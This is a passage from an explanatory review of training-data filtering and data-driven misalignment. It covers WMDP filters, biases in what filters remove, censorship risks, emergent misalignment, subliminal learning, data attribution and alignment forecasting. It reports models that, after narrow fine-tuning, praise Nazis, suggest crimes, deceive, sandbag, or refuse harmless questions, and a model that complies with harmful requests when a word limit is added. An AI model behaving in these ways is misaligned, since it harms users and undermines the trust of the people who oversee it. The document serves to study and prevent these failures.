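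Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier to scan everything. They tested it alone, in parallel with the name list, and in a two-step filter with the prompted classifier. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

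The small classifier alone gave the filter they chose. At one threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should still get 25 per cent right by guessing, and they measured only the part of each score above that level:

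(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about a third of the original above-chance score. Subtracting the chance level, though reasonable, makes a modest change sound larger, since accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of its original value. Both scores are also close to chance, so small errors have a large effect on the estimate. If each score is off by its full 0.4 points, the above-chance reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 per cent. The unfiltered model was medium-sized and knew little of this material to begin with, so the result doesn't settle how much a larger model would lose.

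At that threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities (general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code and mathematics), though the mathematics results varied more across thresholds.

The two-step filter did not lower models' scores on the hazardous questions, even though it added the classifier that had scored best on the synthetic test. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered data, though the difference may be noise. Adding the list of names did no harm but brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of the documents the list would flag.

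Chen and colleagues suggest that the real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A language model's answer to an exam question is short and stays on topic, while a web page may contain one useful paragraph in a long argument about something else. They also suspect that what counts as harmful is too subtle to specify in a prompt, and that a model learns it better from labelled examples.

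The synthetic test favoured a classifier that did not help, even though it should have been a fairly good guide, since its harmful documents and the final evaluation both came from WMDP questions. The researchers also read some of the documents their filters had flagged and agreed with the flags. That is a useful check on precision, but it can't show what a filter missed. A developer choosing between classifiers would do better to have people label pages from the corpus itself, even if they can label only a few hundred.

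### What filters remove by mistake

Harmless documents that a filter discards often have something in common, such as the people they mention. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out which filters developers use. They identified eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked websites and selection for quality. Many recent reports mentioned no harm filter or described one only in general terms, and few developers published the code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes its safety filtering in general terms, naming the kinds of material removed but giving no error rates.

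Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They matched people's names in the documents to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in the West.

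| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, judged by likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
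| Quality, judged by likeness to pages that Reddit users shared | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The five filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men, and usually more often. Women were already a minority of the people mentioned, so these filters made the imbalance slightly worse. The toxicity classifiers removed under 1 per cent of the mentions in every group.

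Some of these removals were probably intended. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A developer who wants no pornography in the data will not consider that a mistake. The slur list is harder to defend, because its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", which are weak evidence of hatred.

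The choice of filter matters a great deal because different filters flag different text as harmful. Of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36 per cent. The two quality filters removed far more text overall, but they kept a higher share of harmful sentences than of other sentences. The stricter one kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of those that another filter had flagged. A developer who relies on quality filtering for safety could therefore increase the concentration of harmful text in the training data.

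A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The list of sexual words flagged 77 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61 per cent of sentences mentioning women, 47 per cent of those mentioning men, and 99 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because it contained no words specific to transgender people.

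Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the percentages show which filter flagged a sentence more than how often a filter would remove an ordinary web mention of a transgender person. The Central American figure is so uniform that it may come from a small set of very similar pages. The earlier study's rates are lower, but they are a better guide to how much text a developer would likely lose, because that study started from unfiltered text.

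For the audit, two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that the filters had flagged. A toxicity classifier had flagged one that described how a doctor examines a wart by scraping off a little skin, but a student wanted to keep it because people with the condition would otherwise lose health information.

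This suggests very low precision, but it's not a fair estimate for the whole web. The researchers included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students saw single sentences without the surrounding page. The students also reached different decisions on 15 per cent of the sentences. Some advertisements for sex work looked like objectification that should be removed, while others seemed worth keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible. When people disagree about the right label, precision and recall depend partly on whom the developer asks to do the labelling.

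The filters also appear to have missed many harmful sentences. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of these concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters aren't built to detect. The guardrails make mistakes too, so these misses are unconfirmed, but they show that a filter may cover only a narrow range of harms.

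### The same tools in the hands of a censor

A filter removes whatever its owner has defined as harmful. With different training examples, a classifier that finds instructions for making weapons could find criticism of a government instead. Ngo and colleagues warned in 2021 that someone could write trigger phrases to remove opposing political views from training data. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) extend this objection to the tools that researchers build to make AI systems safe. They argue that as these tools improve, they also become more useful for censorship and manipulation.

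Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* reporting from 2024 that Chinese AI companies filter out problematic information and compile lists of sensitive keywords, under rules that require AI systems to reflect "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship of the public web can also affect models whose developers never intended to censor anything. Studies have found that Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has already passed through state censorship.

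Removing text before pretraining is an especially thorough form of censorship. If a model never learned about a massacre, it can't describe it, however the user asks, unless later training or the user supplies the information. The user can see when a chatbot refuses to discuss the massacre, but may not realise that information is missing from the model.

Research on filtering training data could help censors, because trained classifiers can remove a viewpoint that no list of keywords would capture, and they are becoming easier to build. But censors already have simpler methods. Word lists are old and inexpensive, and a government can ban foreign models, as China has. Filtering pretraining data also requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing power, whereas anyone who runs a chatbot can change its standing instructions in minutes. These alternatives weaken the objection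 that safety research makes censorship possible, but they don't answer it completely.

Ball and Hackemann don't want researchers to stop. They think the harms these tools prevent are real, and they propose independent audits, more disclosure and competition between models, so that no single company or state decides what everyone can learn. Laws can require disclosure in some countries, but they offer little protection where the government is the censor. There, outsiders would have to test the finished model for missing information, and existing tests cover only a few countries and topics.

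The objection seems strongest against filters that nobody outside the company can examine, and Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey found that developers have become less open about theirs. A developer could publish the written definition of what the filter removes, the share of the corpus it removed, its error rates on real pages, and how often it flags text about different groups. Publishing a complete list of the documents removed by a weapons filter would direct people to the most dangerous pages, so independent auditors could instead read a sample and check that it contains weapons instructions and no political criticism.

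## Harms that come from data that looks harmless

A language model could be harmful even if a filter had assessed every training document as well as a careful expert would, because the filter assesses documents one at a time and the model learns from all of them together. A model can pick up a pattern that runs through thousands of examples and apply it to situations that none of them mention. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict such effects before training. They note that inspecting the data at face value is often not enough to tell whether a model will misbehave.

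### Narrow flaws that spread

Emergent misalignment is the spread of one narrow flaw into broadly bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the training data contained no examples of any of these.

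Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code. Those models did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem. In another control, the user asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, and models trained on these examples also appeared normal. A scanner for security holes would have treated the two insecure datasets alike, although only one seemed to do harm.

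Later results make the educational control less reassuring. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. When given the standing instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they also gave broadly misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model did not. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4.1 when their test questions contained cues from the training prompts. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code seems to have tied the bad behaviour to a context without preventing it.

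Training on wrong answers to ordinary questions can make a model broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote three answers to each question, one correct, one with an obvious error and one with a subtle error. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

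Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because obvious errors produced more absurd replies, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Still, the examples that a reviewer would find hardest to spot did at least as much damage as the obvious ones.

The OpenAI researchers also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of fixed size. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment once it made up 25 per cent of the data, and insecure code did so at 75 per cent. These thresholds depend on the test questions, so smaller shares may still do harm. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the prompt asked for an answer as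 a Python string, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time.

An experiment with recipes shows how easily a tester could miss this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a collection in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the collection, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which include one from a user who is bored on a road trip. When that question was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. A tester who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes would have had little reason to try that change.

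Correcting the model afterwards has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce the misalignment score of a model misaligned by insecure code to 0.1 per cent. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, the models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code examples.

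Training examples can lead to harm even when they contain no mistake that matters. In *Weird generalization* (2025), Betley and other researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered questions on unrelated subjects as though it were the nineteenth century. A filter for harmful content would not catch old bird names.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they are more likely to give it. They found an internal feature of GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the model misbehave without fine-tuning, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

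Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. Fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and "evilness" averaged −0.73. If Li and Dai's team is right, a developer can predict the spread fairly well, but still has to think of which questions to measure.

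### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

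The trait transfers only if the teacher and the student share a base model, so that both start from the same pretrained parameters. Giving the teacher its trait shifts those parameters, which slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. When the student learns to imitate the numbers, its parameters tend to shift in the same direction. Imitating them does not have this effect on a student with a different base model.

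Nobody could tell from reading a list of numbers that the model that wrote it liked owls, but a developer can keep a record of which model wrote each piece of synthetic training data. The risk is greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write examples for another version built on the same base, and the developer could avoid it by using a model with a different base to write them. Ordinary web text should be much less of a concern, because a model that begins pretraining from new random parameters doesn't share a base with any of the people or models that wrote the text.

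Subliminal learning also complicates the evidence on emergent misalignment. OpenAI had GPT-4o write the bad advice and then trained GPT-4o on it, so some of the misalignment could have come from hidden traces of the instruction to answer badly. Further experiments make this unlikely to be the full explanation. In one, Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment in another model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers, so it learned only from a score and not from a teacher's text.

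For the other experiment, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used chemistry answers that people had written on the StackOverflow network. One dataset had the answers with the most upvotes, and another had those with the most downvotes. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more of it.

Surprisingly, even the best answers did some damage. They may not have taught the model anything bad, since further training of almost any kind can undo some of a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) account for this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by comparing a model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, and they count only the difference as emergent misalignment. Similarly, the difference between the results for the two sets of chemistry answers is better evidence about the effect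 of their content than either result alone.

### Facts that a model pieces together

Filters for dangerous knowledge can also fail because a model may work out a fact that no single document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on training documents that are not in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated an early form in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, including one that answers in German, but gave no examples of that chatbot's replies. When a prompt then told a model that it was this chatbot, the model could answer in German. This worked only when the training data included each description in many different wordings.

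In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then name the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, although no training document had identified it. They were concerned that filtering out every explicit statement of a dangerous fact may leave enough hints for a model to recover it.

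Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Every distance in their dataset was evidence for a single fact, the city's identity, whereas a method for making a weapon has many steps, and harmless documents may contain no evidence of some of the practical details. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to assume that a filter has removed a fact, but weak evidence that a model could reconstruct a whole procedure.

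In a later experiment in *Weird generalization*, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 short questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. One answer, for example, gave Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless and would also fit many other people, so a reviewer who read only a few would probably not connect them to Hitler. A model fine-tuned on all of them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

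### Cues that nobody meant to include

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each intended to teach one thing. Examples within a dataset tend to share similar wording and layout, which the model may learn to use as cues for how to behave. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Tülu 3, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data.

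The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model sometimes writes code in response to formally worded requests that have nothing to do with programming. Of the 940,000 training examples, 220 teach the model that the Allen Institute made it, and it sometimes claims that the institute made other companies' models too.

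One dataset of about 11,000 prompts was supposed to make Tülu 3 less sycophantic by teaching it to push back against users. About 250 of the prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant replies that he didn't. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. All of the roughly 250 answers were accurate, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the problem.

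Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models with different numbers of these examples. Models rejected fewer real inventions when the researchers removed some of the examples or added questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. Adding these questions supplied the missing contrast and fixed much of the fault. The models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false inventions, as the dataset was supposed to teach them to do.

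Later training does not always remove a bad association that a model learned from earlier data. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics datasets. Many of the answers in that dataset use a Python package for algebra that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50 per cent more often, made up the package's results and got more answers wrong. This behaviour persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics.

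Commercial models make similar mistakes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as an amusing riddle. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues found these cases with a program that searches for failures, so the cases don't show how often ordinary users encounter such mistakes. But the parent's message shows how a formatting habit or turn of phrase in the data could affect someone who needs help.

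### Tracing bad behaviour to its examples

If a model misbehaves, its developer may be able to find the examples responsible and train again without them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned.

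They gave each training example an influence score, an estimate of how much it had pushed the model towards misaligned answers. To calculate it, they compared the change that training on the example would make to the model's parameters with the change that would make the misaligned answers more likely. They then retrained the model with different fifths of the examples removed. Removing the most influential fifth reduced misaligned answers to about 40 per cent. Removing the least influential fifth increased them to almost 55 per cent, and removing a random fifth made hardly any difference.

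The influence scores were clearly informative, but the best removal based on them eliminated only a ninth of the misalignment. The misalignment did not come from a small group of examples, since training on a random 5 per cent of the dataset, about 295 examples, made the model at least as misaligned as training on all of it. WildGuard, a classifier that rates text for harmfulness, helped less than the influence scores. Removing the fifth of the dataset that it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment.

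A developer who knew what the influential examples had in common could look for it before training. Paulo and colleagues found that overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but only moderately. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI finding that subtle errors did slightly more damage, though both effects are small. The scores also depended on the model. Using another model's scores to choose what to remove was usually less effective, and on two of the three datasets, some models' scores were negatively correlated with each other.

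Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, had more success with a fault that arose by accident. They studied OLMo 2, which its developers had trained on 378,341 pairs of answers, using GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each pair. Before this training, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but it complied with some when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On the researchers' test prompts, 7.6 per cent of its answers were harmful.

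To find the cause, they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed a harmful answer and a harmless one, and took the difference between the two. This gave them a list of numbers, *b*, that represents the bad behaviour. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, which gave a list *d*, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction:

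score = (*b* · *d*) ÷ (‖*b*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

A score near 1 means training on the pair pushes the model towards the bad behaviour, and a score near −1 means it pushes the other way. The researchers then either removed 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, or swapped their labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. They retrained the model each time.

| How the researchers chose the 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers after removal | Harmful answers after swapping |
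|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| By the score above | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt the model's ability to do mathematics or follow instructions. Swapping labels reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 72.5 to about 68 per cent, but random swaps did the same, so the loss probably came from reversing correct labels. The researchers got the lowest rate of harmful answers, 1.2 per cent, by removing all the pairs that involved four of the 20 language models that had written the answers.

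In many of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful and GPT-4o had preferred the answer that complied. A person reading them would have seen the mistake. Removing just 3,000 pairs by toxicity rating cut harmful answers to 3.5 per cent, a better result than removing the same number by score. Careful reading would have prevented much of this fault, though readers probably would not have foreseen that a word limit would trigger it.

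Both attribution methods need a model that already misbehaves, so developers can use them to improve the next training run but not to foresee harms before the first. Chen and colleagues removed examples that their forecasting method flagged in UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. The resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment but were little better in open conversation.

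### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of these experiments start with a finished model and fine-tune it on a few thousand similar examples. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens on every subject, and the same effects may be weaker or absent there.

Even in fine-tuning, emergent misalignment does not affect every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, running each twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once. If large models are more susceptible, a developer who tests a dataset on a small model could miss the problem. But size can't be the only factor, because training on bad advice misaligned every model that Paulo and colleagues tested, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

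Stopping training early may prevent some of this misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Early stopping is practical for a short fine-tuning run with frequent tests, but much less so for one flawed source in a pretraining mixture, because the developer can't stop training on that source alone without knowing that it is the problem.

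Pretraining data contains a lot of insecure code and bad advice, but it does not make every model malicious. One plausible reason is that the surrounding text shows who is speaking. A model can learn that careless strangers on a forum give bad advice without learning to give it as an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, every wrong answer comes from the assistant itself. Pretraining text about AI systems may be an exception, because a model could take it as a description of how it should behave.

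If the OpenAI account is right, pretraining still matters because it supplies the malicious characters that later training brings out. Removing those characters would require removing much of fiction and history. Wang and colleagues instead advise developers to prioritize checking the data they use near the end of training. That seems sensible, because these datasets are small enough to examine closely, and a few hundred examples can change how a model behaves.

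There is less evidence that harmless-looking data can give a model dangerous capabilities than that it can give it harmful propensities. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter, and whether filtering data on one subject can substantially change a model's capabilities in another. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning mostly change propensities, and models in the out-of-context experiments recovered only simple facts. None of this research shows a model gaining a dangerous technical skill from a filtered pretraining corpus.

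Researchers would find it hard to test whether a model had inferred dangerous knowledge from harmless data. If a model trained on filtered data could still answer questions about a weapon, it might have inferred the answers from harmless chemistry, or it might have learned them from documents the filter missed. To tell which, researchers would need to know almost everything the filter had let through.

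## Predicting a dataset's effects with small trial runs and forecasts

Besides inspecting the data, developers can train small, cheap models on each candidate dataset and compare the results, or try to forecast what a dataset would do to a particular model without training that model on it. Trial runs are common for pretraining data, and developers mostly use them to find text that makes a model more capable. Forecasting is newer, and researchers have used it to predict unwanted behaviour from the start.

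### Choosing data with small models

For a trial run, a developer prepares several versions of the training data, perhaps with strict and loose filters, and trains a small model on each. The developer runs the same tests on every small model, then trains the large model on the version that produced the best results. This assumes that the best data for a small model is also the best for a large one. Developers rarely check this assumption, because they would have to train the large model on the other versions too.

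Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small training runs predict which dataset is better for a larger model, although their largest model had only 1 billion parameters. They prepared 25 versions of pretraining data from public collections, which differed in their sources, deduplication and quality filters. On each version they trained models of 14 sizes, starting at 4 million parameters, with three random seeds (different starting parameters and document orders). For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that scored higher with small models also did so at 1 billion parameters. The scores came from ten multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense.

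Trial runs with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is good accuracy given that each small model needed only about 2 per cent of the larger model's computation. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so roughly 60 of the predictions were wrong. Some of these errors were probably between datasets with similar results, since two runs on the same data can differ by a couple of percentage points.

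A developer can also train models of several sizes on each dataset and extend the trend. Magnusson and colleagues did this with two fitted curves:

loss = A ÷ C^r + E

accuracy = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (loss − L₀))) + b

C is the amount of computation, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small runs. The first curve describes how the loss falls towards a floor, E, as computation grows, and the second converts the loss into a test score. This method can in principle identify a dataset that starts behind and later overtakes another, which a ranking at one size cannot do. But none of the eight versions they tried predicted winners better than the simple ranking did for the same computation. They often saw one trend overtake another but had difficulty telling real crossovers from noise.

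The result of a trial can also depend on the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on a public web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original dataset produced the better model at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. Whoever trains the large model will tune the learning rate to suit the data, so a trial should predict how each dataset performs at its own best settings.

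Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for how one training step changes the error on test text:

change in error ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Here η is the learning rate, g_train and g_test are the directions in which error rises fastest on the training data and the test text, and H describes the curvature of the test error. When η is very small, the first term dominates, and it depends on how much learning the training data also helps with the test text. The second term grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can reverse the ranking of two datasets.

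They therefore recommend running trials with a learning rate at least thirty times smaller than usual. Across 23 datasets, the small models' ranking then closely matched that of tuned 1-billion-parameter models (rank correlation above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order).

The two studies ranked datasets by test scores or by error in predicting general text, and neither measured a harm. A dataset rich in hazardous virology could do well on both measures. A developer could run the same trial with a test of hazardous knowledge, but a small model would mostly guess the answers. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, instead of counting how often it picks that answer. With this measure, results from very small models predicted more than 80 per cent of the winners on several benchmarks, using 0.01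 per cent of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter models.

They also suggest that a model may give more probability to all the answer options, including the wrong ones, simply because it has read more about the subject. A developer could use this as an early check on whether a filter has removed most of the text on a dangerous subject, although nobody in the study tried this.

### Why a harm can be absent from the small model

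A dataset can seem safe in a trial on a small model and still misalign a larger one, as insecure code did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. The simplest problem with testing for capabilities is that small models may score near chance whatever data they train on, so the trial can't show which dataset would teach a larger model something dangerous. The usefulness of trial runs therefore depends on how abruptly abilities appear as models grow, which researchers have argued about since 2022. That year, Wei and colleagues collected many examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and defined emergent abilities as ones that larger models have and smaller models lack, so they can't be predicted by extending the trend from small models.

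Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose, for example, that an addition problem has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right about 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). If its accuracy per digit rises to 53 per cent, it gets the whole answer right 8 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it does so 81 per cent of the time. GPT-3's addition scores jumped in almost the same pattern, so steady improvement on single digits could account for the jump.

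Later results support part of this argument. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models on two programming tests in the usual way, marking each answer right or wrong, they could predict almost nothing about the larger models. When they used the probability a small model gave to the correct answer, they predicted which dataset would produce the better larger model about 80 per cent of the time. On two mathematics tests, the same change did not help them predict how many problems the larger models would solve. They could predict only the probabilities those models would give to the correct answers.

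A measure that rises gradually may give earlier warning of misuse, but the harm can still arrive suddenly. A weapon recipe with one wrong step may be useless, in which case the model becomes dangerous only when it gets nearly every step right.

Trial models also train on less text. In the *DataDecide* experiments, a model with 150 million parameters trained on about 15 billion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion. If the larger model's training data includes twenty pages on a rare subject, the smaller model's will include about three. A developer studying flattery would also have to post-train the trial models.

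The gap in scale between a trial model and the final product is often much larger than in these studies. Judging by its active parameters and training tokens, Beam took about 5,000 times as much computation as the largest *DataDecide* models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments with small models can't establish on their own whether their results will hold at a larger scale. Predictions of overall loss have a good record, and one team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. However, several studies have found that the trends behind these predictions hold only while the composition of the data stays the same, and a data intervention changes it.

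### Forecasting misbehaviour from fine-tuning data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, published in September 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to predict a dataset's effect on a model before the model is trained on it. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure mode more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

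Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one field. In the finance dataset, for example, the assistant predicts prices with unjustified confidence, and in the history dataset it refuses harmless questions about the Renaissance. GPT-4o drafted these answers. The researchers kept an answer only if GPT-5 confirmed the failure and judged that a safety reviewer would not flag it, so the examples are hard to catch by reading. Another six contain ordinary, accurate answers. The remaining 16 come from two real post-training collections, UltraChat and Dolci, and the researchers mixed bad examples into most of these 16.

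The researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning to measure the actual effects. They used 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, and each question had four answers, one of them misaligned. Each model answered every question 20 times. In one question on sycophancy, a user wants approval for putting all their savings into risky investments, and the misaligned answer praises their instinct.

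A failure counted as having "emerged" only if the increase met two conditions. It had to be statistically significant when each question was compared with itself before and after training (p < 0.05 on a one-sided Wilcoxon test). The average increase also had to exceed a threshold:

threshold = m + K × s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the changes produced by training each model on the six datasets of accurate answers. The researchers chose K for each model so that harmless training would exceed the threshold no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Without this condition, they would have counted the small shifts that almost any fine-tuning causes. Even so, 14 of the 95 emerged cases in the final test involved an average rise of only 2 percentage points or less.

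Of the 426 cases in that test, those 95, or 22.3 per cent, had emerged. The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and other datasets. A developer is in a similar position when they know how existing models responded to old data and want to know how a stronger model will respond to new data.

The forecaster uses four signals:

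- Frequency is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
- Coherence is how consistently the dataset encourages that failure. GPT-5 searches the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100.
- Breadth is the highest coherence score that the dataset receives for any of the failure modes.
- Susceptibility is how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

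A logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability, combines them. With each signal rescaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, the fitted formula is:

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × frequency − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × susceptibility

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

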